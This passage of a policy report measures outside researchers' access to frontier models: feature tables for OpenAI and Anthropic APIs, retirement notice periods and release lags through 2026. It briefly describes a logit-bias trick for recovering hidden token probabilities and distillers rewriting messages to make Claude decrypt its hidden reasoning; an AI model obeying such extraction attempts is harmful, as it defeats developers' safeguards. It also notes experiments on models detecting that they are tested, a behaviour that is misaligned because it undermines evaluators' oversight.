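The hardest problem is that a study abandoned for lack of access leaves no paper to count. Bucknall and Trager's interviews include several examples. One academic said there were "entire projects" the lab might have done with access, but it had settled on others. Another wanted to know how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour but saw no way to find out without fine-tuning a strong model, and the largest open models were too expensive and complicated to fine-tune. A third wanted to find the mechanism by which models keep track of variables (as in "let X denote sunflowers"), but the open models available to inspect did this poorly, which raised doubts about whether they were worth studying.

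Suppose outsiders plan 100 projects, half on closed models and half on open ones, and a change in access blocks 20 of the closed-model projects. If the researchers switch those projects to open models, the closed-model share of published papers falls from 50% to 30%. If they give up and publish nothing, it falls to 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. If they replace them with 20 easier projects on closed models, it stays at 50%. The field loses the same 20 studies in each case, but even careful coding of the published papers would not reveal this.

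Surveys could fill some of this gap. The 12 interviews can't, because Bucknall and Trager chose people to cover a range of jobs and research areas, so "seven out of 12" is not an estimate for the field. They also spoke to them only once. A survey that measured a trend would ask the same questions every year and calculate:

lost-project rate = projects stopped or changed for lack of access ÷ projects seriously considered

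*To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) offers a template from a different field. Its survey asked people who work on AI systems whether they or their organisation had abandoned any, at what stage, and which reasons from a list applied. It also asked about systems that went ahead although the respondent thought they should not have. A survey about access could ask each researcher about the last three projects she seriously considered, whether or not she finished them. It should record the model and feature she needed, when any obstacle arose, and what she did instead. The date matters because obstacles can disappear. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees had mediocre results with an older OpenAI model and started thinking about the project again once ChatGPT was available through the API.

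The list of reasons should include ordinary ones. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), experts in AI safety and ethics ranked lack of time as the top barrier to research with human participants, ahead of funding and access to participants. A questionnaire that asked only about model access would not reveal whether most projects had ended for lack of time.

The survey should also go to people on fellowships, grant recipients and unsuccessful applicants to access programmes, because a list of published authors misses those who gave up before publishing anything. Researchers with a grievance are more likely to reply, which would inflate the rate in any one year. The trend is more reliable if the response rate stays similar and some of the same people answer each time, but a public row about access just before the survey could still distort it.

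Grant applications would provide a record that depends less on memory, because they are dated and many probably name the models and methods the applicant plans to use. A funder could compare each successful proposal with any resulting paper, then ask the researchers about every project that switched models or never produced a paper.

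## Building a dated record of API features

Counts of papers omit the studies that researchers abandoned. Developers' documentation shows what an ordinary customer could have done with a model on a given day, whether or not anyone did it. A dated record of the API features in that documentation measures the depth of access for the largest group of outsiders, those with only a paid account.

### How to fill a cell

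The record is a table with a row for each feature and a column for each model. The version here has eight rows:

- log probabilities
- base models, before their training as assistants
- fine-tuning
- prefilled answers, where the researcher writes the opening words of a reply and the model continues from there
- sampling controls such as temperature, which sets how random the choice of each token is
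- raw reasoning traces
- dated snapshots
- identity checks

Each cell has one of four states. A feature is "available" if all customers can use it, and "restricted" if only some can or if customers get a reduced form. It is "withdrawn" if customers had it and lost it, and "never offered" if they never had it. Missing evidence needs a separate label, "not confirmed", or readers will assume the developer never offered the feature. Each cell also records the date the state began, the source, and the date someone saved a copy of the source.

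Developers' lists of changes are the place to start. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) cover October 2024 to November 2026, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists closures of models and endpoints back to June 2022. One list per company is not enough, because a change can appear in one list and be missing from another. For example, OpenAI began closing its fine-tuning service on 7 May 2026 and published the schedule in *Deprecations*, but the only two entries for that day in its *Changelog* (2026) are about voice models and a coding plug-in.

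The changelogs of client libraries, the code that programmers use to call an API, can date a feature to within a few days. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2023) for its TypeScript library shows that log probabilities for chat models were added on 17 December 2023.

Saving copies is important because developers rewrite these pages. The Codex entry in OpenAI's *Deprecations* describes a closure in March 2023 but recommends GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as the replacement. In June 2026, the page recommended replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5.5, but the August copy recommends GPT-5.6 Sol. Those edits are harmless, but whole pages disappear too. The address that led to Anthropic's migration guide for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 now leads to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

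A direct test is better evidence than any of these pages. Once a month, someone could send each model one small request per feature and save the reply or the error message. Part of this is easy for Anthropic's models, because its API has let programs look up each model's capabilities since March 2026. The record also has to name the platform, because access can differ between platforms. The thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* describes an error one user got when requesting log probabilities from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash through an interface that imitates OpenAI's. Google's own interface might have accepted the request. When Anthropic retired Claude Haiku 3.5 from its own API in February 2026, the model stayed available on Amazon's and Google's clouds.

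### The record up to November 2026

The entries below are for customers of each developer's own API.

| OpenAI feature | State and dates | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | Missing from chat models until December 2023, then available; not confirmed for GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI's *Changelog* (2023) |
| Base models | Original GPT-3 models withdrawn on 4 January 2024; their replacements due to close on 28 September 2026 | OpenAI's *Deprecations* |
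| Fine-tuning | Restricted since 7 May 2026; ends on 6 January 2027 | OpenAI's *Deprecations* |
| Prefilled answers, sampling controls, raw reasoning traces | Not confirmed for GPT-6.2 Astra | None |
| Dated snapshots | Available since 2023; not confirmed for GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI's *Deprecations* |
| Identity checks | Separate approval for some cybersecurity models since 7 August 2026; otherwise not confirmed | OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) |

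| Anthropic feature | State and dates | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities, base models, fine-tuning | No sign of an offer since October 2024 | Anthropic |
| Prefilled answers | Missing from Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) and from Fable 5.2; still on Haiku 4.5 in October 2026 | Anthropic |
| Sampling controls | Missing from Opus 4.7 (16 April 2026) and from Fable 5.2; still on Sonnet 4.6 in November 2026 | Anthropic |
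| Raw reasoning traces | Available on Sonnet 3.7 (24 February 2025); only summaries from Claude 4 onwards; withdrawn with Sonnet 3.7 on 19 February 2026 | Anthropic |
| Dated snapshots | Available on models up to Sonnet 4.5; the name of Fable 5.2 has a version number but no date | Anthropic |
| Identity checks | None for Fable 5.2; Mythos 5.2 only for verified organisations | Anthropic |

Google's column is nearly empty. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) lists Gemini 1.5 Pro as retired on 24 September 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as due to retire on 20 October 2026. TanStack's *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions*, a guide to a third-party library, has an example that passes a temperature to Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is weak evidence that Google's API accepts the setting, and there is no similar evidence for the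 other rows. Google therefore has no coverage figure below.

### Codex and the base models

Codex was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on code. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down four Codex models on 23 March, so the withdrawal is confirmed. Willison criticised the three days' notice in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*. The models had been free for more than a year, and people were using them for much more than code.

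*Deprecations* lists the main Codex model, code-davinci-002, a second time, with a shutdown date of 4 January 2024. Some users may have kept access after the general closure, so the record should include both dates until someone finds out which users each applied to. The second listing is under OpenAI's base models, so researchers lost a base model as well as a coding tool.

OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 base models on that same day in January 2024 and replaced them with two new ones, babbage-002 and davinci-002. In September 2025 it announced that it would shut these down a year later, along with other older models whose usage was declining. It suggested small chat models as replacements, but researchers can't use these to study a model before its training as an assistant. OpenAI's list has no base version of GPT-4 or any newer model, which fits the earlier account that outsiders got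 GPT-4's base version by special arrangement.

Separate rows for each feature can also mislead, as with the two new base models. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning jobs on them on 28 October 2024. For nearly two years after that, customers could use a base model and could fine-tune other models, but could not fine-tune a base model. If a common kind of study needs two features together, the record should include a row for the pair.

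### Log probabilities

OpenAI's older completion models never lost log probabilities, so it is slightly wrong to say that the feature "returned" in 2023. The newer chat models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, lacked it. In *Is `logprobs` being deprecated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users complained that this blocked work with probabilistic methods. OpenAI promised the feature at its 2023 developer conference, but in *Accessing logprob from API*, a user who tried it straight away reported an error message. The feature arrived in mid-December, about nine months after GPT-4.

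From the start, the new version gave customers the probabilities of at most five candidate tokens at each position, as OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) shows. According to *Logprobs in ChatCompletion?*, the feature did not yet work with fine-tuned models or the version of GPT-4 that accepted images.

For a while, researchers could get around the limit of five. The API also let customers add a bias to any token, which made the model more likely to choose it. If a token's true probability is p and the researcher adds a bias b to that token alone, the API reports

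p′ = p·e^b ÷ (1 − p + p·e^b)

A token with a probability of 0.0001 and a bias of 10 comes out at about 69%, which easily puts it in the top five. The researcher then works backwards to the true value:

p = p′ ÷ (p′ + e^b·(1 − p′))

By repeating this for every token, she can recover the model's full set of probabilities. kinianlo, who wrote up a general form of the method, later added a note that it no longer works because OpenAI had begun to return the probabilities from before the bias is applied. The note is undated, so it confirms the later limit but not that it came in 2024. kinianlo gives no reason for the change, but the leaks about models' architecture mentioned earlier are an obvious possible reason.

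### Fine-tuning

OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3. In July 2023 it said that customers who had fine-tuned older models would get priority for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and in August it announced a new fine-tuning service. By 2026 the fine-tuned models on its deprecation list included versions of GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini, a reasoning model from April 2025. A user's list in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* adds GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Fine-tuning therefore expanded to more models between 2023 and 2025, but the dates in these names are those of the underlying models, so the day fine-tuning opened for each one has to come from another source. GPT-5.1 is on the same list without the fine-tuning label that those models carry, so the service may have fallen behind the frontier before OpenAI began to close it.

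OpenAI is closing fine-tuning in three steps. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model cannot start. Since 2 July, those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days cannot create new ones. From 6 January 2027, nobody else can either. Existing fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on, and the retirement date for several of those base models was 23 October 2026. OpenAI gave no reason for the closure in its notice.

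Fine-tuning at OpenAI therefore ended in May 2026 for new research groups, but it was still available in November to established groups with a model in regular use. A single cell can't be correct for both, and a record that used only the last date would hide eight months in which new groups couldn't fine-tune.

### Reasoning traces

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, from February 2025, could show its thinking step by step. The Claude 4 models replaced this in May 2025 with a summary, and returned the full text only in encrypted form. Customers can pass the encrypted text back to the model in the next turn of a conversation, but they can't read it. From Opus 4.7 onwards, customers get the summary only if they ask for it. According to the release notes for Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, "The raw chain of thought is never returned".

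In the autumn Anthropic also stopped customers from editing the conversation around the encrypted blocks. On Fable 5.1 this applied to accounts created since 31 August 2026, and on Fable 5.2 it applies to everyone. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that rivals train their own models on Claude's reasoning, a practice called distillation, often through thousands of fake accounts. They could get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it by rewriting the messages before an encrypted block.

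The explanation is specific and plausible, and Anthropic concedes that such edits also have legitimate uses. In one standard experiment, a model's reasoning mentions that it is probably being tested, and a researcher removes the message that suggested this, keeps the rest of the conversation and runs it again to see whether the model behaves the same way. On Fable 5.2 this produces an error unless she lets the API discard the reasoning, in which case she has changed two things at once.

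With GPT-6.2 Astra, released eight days after Fable 5.2, OpenAI also changed how it preserves reasoning when a customer edits the start of a conversation. OpenAI's decision to hide raw reasoning is usually dated to late 2024, when it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. *Deprecations* lists the retirement of o1-preview but has no entry for hidden reasoning, which is expected because OpenAI had not withdrawn visible reasoning from any earlier model. Confirming the date would require a copy of the documentation from the launch.

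### Prefilled answers and sampling controls

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* called prefilling a "unique ability" of Claude users. Seven months later, Opus 4.6 did not support it. Prefilling lets safety researchers easily test how a model continues a reply they have started. They can open the reply with a lie, or with the first step of a harmful plan, and see whether the model corrects itself. The migration guide for Fable 5.2 recommends instructions in the system prompt instead. These can tell a model how to begin its reply, but the model may not comply, and the words are presented to it as someone else's.

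Anthropic removed the sampling controls in stages. With Opus 4.1, in August 2025, customers could set temperature or top-p (which limits the choice to the most likely tokens) but not both, and Anthropic kept that rule for Sonnet 4.5. With Opus 4.7, in April 2026, any value other than the default produced an error. In August 2026, the company removed the settings from its Python library.

The candidate changes to both features in 2026 are confirmed, at least for Anthropic. The release notes don't include a reason for either change. According to a November 2026 entry, text from Sonnet 4.6 might not carry Anthropic's watermark if the customer has changed the temperature. A company that wants to watermark its models' output therefore has some reason to fix the sampling settings. This may have influenced Anthropic's decision about sampling, but that is a guess.

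### Losses that no one announces

Developers warn customers before shutting down a model because the customers' programs will stop working. When a new model lacks a feature, existing programs keep running on the old model. Each customer encounters the loss only when upgrading, and it looks like just another change the upgrade requires.

For example, Anthropic's launch entry for Opus 4.7, dated 16 April 2026, mentions "API breaking changes" and refers readers to the migration guide. The first entry to name the sampling controls appeared six weeks later and noted that Opus 4.8 had the same limit. Someone who read the guide listed the removals in *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* and found more than the announcement had implied.

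Researchers lose the feature completely when the last old model that has it is retired, and that is even easier to miss. Anthropic's entry for 19 February 2026 announces the retirement of Sonnet 3.7 and recommends Sonnet 4.6. It does not mention reasoning, although Sonnet 3.7 was the last Claude model to show its reasoning in full. A newer version of OpenAI's list has a separate table for features and endpoints, which helps with products such as its evaluation tools. But a setting that a new model never had would not appear there either.

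The remedy is to fill in the row for every existing feature each time a developer releases a new flagship model, including features the announcement doesn't mention.

### Dated snapshots and the papers that depend on them

Snapshots let a researcher use the same model throughout a study and let other people check the result. OpenAI gave Codex users three days' notice before retiring the model, but it now promises at least six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews.

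Anthropic, by contrast, has shortened the notice it gives before retiring a model. It gave 181 days for Claude 2 and Sonnet 3, 189 for Opus 3, 76 for Sonnet 3.5 and 114 for Sonnet 3.7. Every retirement announced since December 2025 has had between 60 and 62 days. A research group that starts a three-month study on a Claude model can now lose the model before the study ends, even if no retirement had been announced when it began. A partial remedy is that Anthropic has invited researchers, in most of its retirement notices since January 2026, to request continued access through its External Researcher Access Program. The state of those models for researchers is therefore "restricted".

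Comparing how long models stay in service makes recent models look shorter-lived than they are, a bias that notice periods don't have. A model from 2025 that has already reached its retirement date must have had a short life, and longer-lived models of the same age, such as GPT-4.1, are left out because they have no such date. This bias affects the comparison between GPT-4's June 2023 snapshot, which had about 40 months before its shutdown date, and later models such as o1, which had 22, and GPT-5, which had 16.

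Some names never referred to a fixed model. OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and the company released or updated it four times between 5 May and 6 August 2026. The name alone therefore doesn't identify which model a researcher tested.

Wolfrath and colleagues measured how model retirement affects published work. They searched PubMed for papers since 2022 that applied a named language model to a biomedical task, and used a dated snapshot of GPT-4o to extract model names from 61,077 abstracts. They then looked up release and retirement dates for the 50 most common models. This gave 8,931 model mentions in 5,242 papers.

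In 42% of the mentions, the model had already been retired when the paper appeared or was due to be retired within two years. The share rises to 54% when we count only mentions of commercial models with a tracked life cycle, leaving out open-weight models and some consumer products, which have no retirement date. Only 2.9% of all mentions are of models retired before publication, but the share is much higher for some models. Of the 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5, 57 came out after Anthropic had retired it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, 43 of 101 papers came out after its retirement.

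The 2.9% is probably too low. Wolfrath and colleagues give GPT-3.5 Turbo a single retirement date, 23 October 2026, and count no paper as published after it. But OpenAI shut down two of that model's snapshots in September 2024, so any later paper that used one of them described a version nobody could run. The same problem affects GPT-4, whose March 2023 snapshot closed in March 2026.

The 42% could rise or fall. Many of the retirement dates were still in the future when the researchers collected them in July 2026, and developers change their plans. OpenAI kept GPT-4's first snapshot running for 21 months past the guaranteed date that had deterred the *HarmBench* team. On the other hand, the study treats GPT-4o, which appears in 1,302 papers, as having no retirement date. A November 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum gives its shutdown date as 14 January 2027. If that is right, the share should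 also include every GPT-4o paper published since mid-January 2025.

These figures measure how soon results become impossible to check, not how many studies researchers had to abandon. They also can't show a trend, because the newest papers use the newest models, many of which have no retirement date yet, so recent papers will look safer than they turn out to be. Wolfrath and colleagues' own procedure would no longer work on the current Claude models. They ran GPT-4o at a temperature of zero to get consistent answers, and those Claude models no longer accept that setting.

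### Coverage on the flagship and on any model

The feature coverage calculation excludes identity checks and uses the other seven rows, because counting identity checks would raise coverage even though they are a condition of access. A feature counts only if it is available in full, so a summary of the reasoning does not count. Anthropic's result depends heavily on which models are included.

| Date | Anthropic's flagship | Coverage on the flagship | Coverage on any model served |
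|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2025 | Sonnet 3.7 | 4 of 7 (57%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| 1 June 2025 | Opus 4 | 3 of 7 (43%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| 1 March 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 1–2 of 7 (14–29%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| 17 November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 0–1 of 7 (0–14%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |

The figures are ranges because the newer models' names don't include a date. If Anthropic never changes the model behind a name such as "claude-fable-5-2", the name works as a snapshot and the higher figure is right.

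Coverage on the flagship fell by at least 43 percentage points in under two years, while coverage on any model fell by 14 points. Coverage on any model falls later because old models keep their features until they are retired. The three features left in November 2026 were prefilled answers on Haiku 4.5, sampling controls on Sonnet 4.6 and a dated snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, which was due to be retired on 30 November. A researcher who needed two of these features together had fewer models to choose from than the count suggests.

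OpenAI's cells are good enough for only four features: log probabilities, base models, fine-tuning and dated snapshots. On 1 January 2024, customers could get all four across OpenAI's models, and two of them (log probabilities and snapshots) on GPT-4. On 17 November 2026, a new customer could get one or two of the four across OpenAI's models, assuming the last base models closed on schedule. An existing customer who still qualified for fine-tuning could get one more. On GPT-6.2 Astra, a new customer could get between zero and two.

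The clearest loss at Anthropic is on the flagship, while at OpenAI it is on the older models, where coverage fell by at least half for new customers. OpenAI's flagship may not have changed. A record of flagships alone might therefore show no loss at OpenAI, even though new customers could no longer fine-tune any of its models.

### What a raw count gets wrong

Coverage gives the loss of temperature control and the loss of fine-tuning the same weight, one-seventh each. A researcher who can't set the temperature can usually still do her study by sampling more replies at the default setting, although she can't make them more or less random. Without fine-tuning, she can't look for dormant abilities or repeat what most of the alignment papers in Bucknall and Trager's sample did.

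The count also depends on how finely the list divides features. If temperature, top-p and top-k (a cap on the number of candidate tokens) each had their own row, Sonnet 3.7 would have had 6 of 9 features, or 67%, and the fall to Fable 5.2 would look even steeper, although the API would be the same.

A fairer measure would list, say, 20 published safety experiments, note which features each one needs, and check every year how many an ordinary customer could run on the flagship and on any model still served. If eight of the experiments needed fine-tuning and one needed a custom temperature, losing fine-tuning would cut the share that can run by 40 percentage points, and losing custom temperature would cut it by 5. The list would have to stay fixed and would reflect its compilers' view of which research is important, but it would account for studies that need two features on the same model.

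## Measuring how far the models outsiders can use trail the frontier

Customers can keep every feature of an API and still fall further behind the frontier if the developer stops selling them its best models. Release lag and the recency gap can both detect this. Release lag is the time between a model's first known internal use and the day a given group of outsiders can use it. The recency gap, defined earlier, compares the best model a group can use with the best one in existence.

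Release lag works well for people with an ordinary API account, because they are waiting for a particular model to go on sale. It is less suitable for people who need downloadable weights, because most closed models never become downloadable and their lag never ends. For this group, it is more useful to measure how long it takes any developer to publish weights for an equally good model.

### Timing a release

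The calculation is a subtraction:

release lag = first date the group could use the model − first date of known internal use

The start and end dates of the lag are both hard to determine. Developers rarely say when their staff began to use a model, so the record often has to start from the announcement. The model must have existed by then, so the measured lag is a minimum. The end date depends on what counts as being able to use the model. A chat subscription is enough for someone who wants help with writing, but a researcher who wants to run ten thousand prompts needs the API.

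Epoch AI's table of models lists both an announcement date and a release date for some models. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, a lag of at least 117 days. xAI announced Grok 3 on 17 February 2025 and offered a beta version through its API on 9 April, 51 days later. But subtracting one column from the other gives a misleading lag for some models. The row for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o has a publication date in May 2024, which would produce a lag of 191 days even though customers had been using GPT-4o since the spring.

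Models that never go on sale can also make the average lag misleading, because it counts only released models. Suppose a developer builds five models in a year and releases three of them, after 10, 20 and 60 days. Their average lag is 30 days. The next year it builds five more but releases only two, after 10 and 20 days, and the average falls to 15 days. By that measure access has improved, although customers got fewer models. Reporting the share of all known models that reached customers within a fixed time, such as 90 days, avoids this problem. In this example, the share falls from 60% to 40%.

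### Baselines from 2019 to 2023

Developers were holding back models as early as February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only a small version. It released larger versions over the following months. RUSI describes this "staged release" as a precedent for the restricted launches of 2026. OpenAI said it wanted to give people time to assess the models and discuss their effects on society. It also shared GPT-2 with selected partners.

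| Model | Start of the clock | Available to | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size | Announced 14 February 2019 | Anyone, as a download, on 5 November 2019 | At least 264 days |
| GPT-3 | Paper published 28 May 2020 | API customers in supported countries, with no waiting list, on 18 November 2021 | At least 539 days |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | Announced December 2021 | Nobody outside | No end date |
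| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | Paper published March 2022 | Nobody outside | No end date |
| PaLM, full size (Google) | Announced April 2022 | No general release | No end date |
| GPT-4 | Training finished August 2022 | ChatGPT subscribers on 14 March 2023 | 195–225 days |
| GPT-4 | Training finished August 2022 | API customers with a payment record on 6 July 2023 | 309–339 days |

The 539-day lag for GPT-3 applies to someone who was never admitted from the waiting list. OpenAI opened a private test of the API in June 2020, and some researchers were using it within weeks. Their lag was a small fraction of 539 days, so the record needs a separate row for people admitted early.

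GPT-4's lag is more informative than the others because OpenAI disclosed when training ended. The lag for ChatGPT subscribers would have been zero if counted from the announcement. For most later models, only the announcement date is available, and comparing lags counted from that date with GPT-4's seven months from the end of training would make developers look much quicker than they used to be. A fair comparison has to use the same starting event for every model.

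These dates also show how easily someone could choose a start date that produces the trend they want. On 1 January 2021, the public had known about GPT-3 for 218 days, but a researcher without an invitation could not use it. Over the next year and a half, DeepMind and Google described several large models that they did not sell. By 17 November 2026, anyone who could pay had access to the newest general-purpose flagships from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Measured from 2021, access for API customers has widened a great deal.

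By 1 August 2023, GPT-4 was generally available to paying developers and no stronger model was publicly known, so the known gap was zero. A trend measured from that date can at best show no change by November 2026, and any month in which a developer restricted its best model looks like a deterioration. Access was unusually open in the summer of 2023 and unusually closed in 2021, so anyone who reports a trend from either date should show the whole series.

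### Restricted releases in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it would not sell the model to ordinary customers. In the system card, its report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic gave the large increase in capabilities as the reason. But according to the announcement, as quoted by Willison, Anthropic's "eventual goal" was to let users deploy "Mythos-class models at scale", and it planned to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model.

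Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, went on general sale 63 days later, on 9 June. Mythos Preview itself had still not reached ordinary customers by 17 November, after 224 days. Which lag matters depends on whether someone needs Mythos Preview itself, for example to check a published result about it, or only an assistant of roughly that ability, which Fable 5 provided at least until the suspension.

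Competitors' releases also affect the recency gap, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose Mythos Preview was as capable as Fable 5, which has an ECI of 162.5. GPT-5.4 Pro, one of the best models on sale in early April, scores 157.7 in Epoch AI's May table, so customers were about 5 points behind. On 23 April OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4, and the gap fell to about 3 points without any change in Anthropic's policy. The exact gap sizes are unreliable because the scores may come from different editions of the index and each has an uncertainty interval several points wide.

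Anthropic then suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in response to the export-control directive of 12 June, which interrupted the general release. According to RUSI, the government was worried that adversaries might exploit a perceived flaw to get around the safeguards, and Anthropic disagreed with the government's assessment. The public still had no model of this class in late June. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a guide on the personal website mythos.one, says Fable 5.1 became generally available on 1 September. The interruption therefore lasted between about two weeks and 81 days.

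Together, the initial delay and the interruption kept ordinary customers from using Anthropic's Mythos-class models for 77 to 144 of the 224 days to 17 November, or between a third and two-thirds of the period. Finding the exact day service resumed would improve this estimate more than refining the formula would.

In July the government's role extended to the developers' lists of partners. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, relays a CNBC report that the administration was deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Previously, Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen those of Daybreak, a similar programme. The report relied on two unnamed people, and the White House called participation voluntary. If the sources are right, a partner list no longer reflects only what a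 developer is willing to share. An organisation could be missing because the developer rejected it, because the government did, or because it never applied.

OpenAI's autumn releases were also staged. Reuters reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out a critical level of cyber capability in the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra. On 3 September OpenAI began giving the model to a limited set of organisations, and said in its launch post that ChatGPT subscribers and API customers would follow over the coming days. The lag for ordinary customers, counted from the Reuters report, was therefore at least 27 days.

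GPT-6.1 Astra had no general release. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October launch after internal safety tests. GPT-6.2 Astra went on general sale on 17 November, 17 to 47 days after GPT-6.1 would have launched. If GPT-6.2 is at least as capable as GPT-6.1, the cancellation delayed customers' access by a few weeks. If OpenAI had to give up some capability to make the model safe to sell, customers still lack some of what GPT-6.1 could do.

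Among the delays with known dates, the shortest was 13 days, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google announced the model on 30 September and first gave access to organisations vetted through its Fairwind programme, which had to agree not to share or resell it. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reports that Google opened the model to paying API customers and to Pro and Ultra subscribers on 13 October.

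The true lag for Argon was longer. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* repeats Google's claims that the model raised its engineers' submissions of AI-written code by more than 35% and that the Chrome team used it to reorganise hundreds of files. Google's staff presumably needed some time to produce those results, but the company did not say when they began using the model.

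The October release also excluded people on Google's free plan, so Argon's lag had not ended for researchers without a budget. The price for everyone else is due to double after 30 November, to $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

### Delays, interruptions and lasting restrictions

The record should classify each event by whether and how it ended, because a single count of "restricted models in 2026" would give a 13-day delay the same weight as a model that never went on sale. In a delay, the group gets the model later than someone else. In an interruption, the group has the model, loses it and gets it back. A restriction is lasting if it is still in force after a period chosen in advance, such as 90 days, which is reasonable but arbitrary.

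| Event in 2026 | Effect on ordinary API customers | Length | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview limited to partners, 7 April | No access to this model | 224 days by 17 November | Lasting |
| First general sale of a Mythos-class model, 9 June | Access to Fable 5 | 63 days after Mythos Preview | Delay |
| Export-control directive, 12 June | Fable 5 suspended | About 14–81 days | Interruption |
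| Mythos 5 and its successors limited to vetted users, since June | No access to the versions with relaxed safeguards | More than five months | Lasting |
| Government approval of partners, reported 17 July | None directly, but harder entry to programmes | End not confirmed | Not classified |
| Staged release of GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Access after selected organisations | At least 27 days | Delay |
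| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, reported 28 September | No access to this version | Replaced by GPT-6.2 on 17 November | Lasting for the version |
| Argon limited to Fairwind, 30 September | Access from 13 October | At least 13 days | Delay |

Almost every change after the start of October helped ordinary customers. Google opened access to Argon, Anthropic put Fable 5.2 on sale on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. Most of the lasting restrictions apply to particular versions, especially those with fewer safeguards. For the strongest model of any kind, the public record of 2026 shows several delays and one serious interruption to general sales, but no permanent end to them.

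The interruption still matters more than its length suggests, because a researcher can plan around a known two-month delay but not around a model that disappears three days after release, halfway through an experiment. Unannounced interruptions would therefore be worth counting separately from the total days lost.

### The lag for people who need weights

Most of these events don't affect people who study a model's internals on their own machines, because none of the restricted models in the table had public weights even after release. These researchers depend on developers that publish weights, such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

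Epoch AI's estimates of the average open-weight lag, about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, show no detectable change. The October estimate was more precisely 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes the May estimate. The interval for the gap in points was also wide, from 0 to 14.

The two editions also average the lag differently. In October 2025 Epoch measured the lag at each capability level that both kinds of model had reached and averaged those lags, so every ECI point had equal weight. In May 2026 it calculated a lag for each day and averaged across days. A long period without a good new open model adds many days with a long lag to the second average, but may cover only a few ECI points in the first. The two averages could therefore differ even for the same models.

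Missing scores also made the gap harder to measure. In October, Epoch warned that the latest gap probably looked too large, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and another recent open model had no ECI yet and were likely to beat DeepSeek-R1. By the following May, gpt-oss-120b had a score of 140.8, slightly below the 142.2 of DeepSeek-R1's May 2025 version. Its score therefore did not narrow the gap as expected, though the intervals around the two scores overlap heavily.

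A tiny difference in score can change the measured lag by months. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, from April 2026, scores 149.94, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.00. If catching up requires a strictly higher score, GLM-5.1 had not caught up with GPT-5, and the lag is counted from GPT-5's release. If 0.06 points is treated as a tie, it had caught up, and the lag is counted from the next clear advance, Gemini 3 Pro. This shortens the lag by 103 days, the time between the releases of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

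The lag also grows every day until a better open model appears. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, it scored 151.6, below Gemini 3 Pro, which was then five months old. If no better open model had followed by 28 May, the lag by the same comparison would have been more than six months.

As with API access, the trend depends on the start date. Epoch found that open models took about 14 months to match GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses the WeirdML benchmark, likewise found that it took more than a year for an open model, Llama 3.1 405B, to match GPT-4's ability. In the summer of 2024, Epoch could not distinguish the same model from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, so the measured gap was zero. OpenAI reopened the gap in September with its first reasoning models. A series from March 2023 to May 2026 therefore shows open models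 catching up much faster than they once did, while one that starts in August 2024 shows them falling behind.

OpenAI published the open model gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and released the closed model GPT-5 two days later. Their scores differ by about 9 points, which shows how far apart a company's open and closed models can be even when it releases them almost together. Recording only that OpenAI has opened its weights would be accurate, but would give readers little information about access to its frontier.

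An average across many benchmarks can hide a longer lag in a researcher's own field. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks and about as well as Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks. Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026 and Opus 4.5 from November 2025, so the lag was four months on the narrow tasks and seven months on the longer attacks. AISI's earlier internal tests had put the gap at six to ten months, which suggests that open models were catching up.

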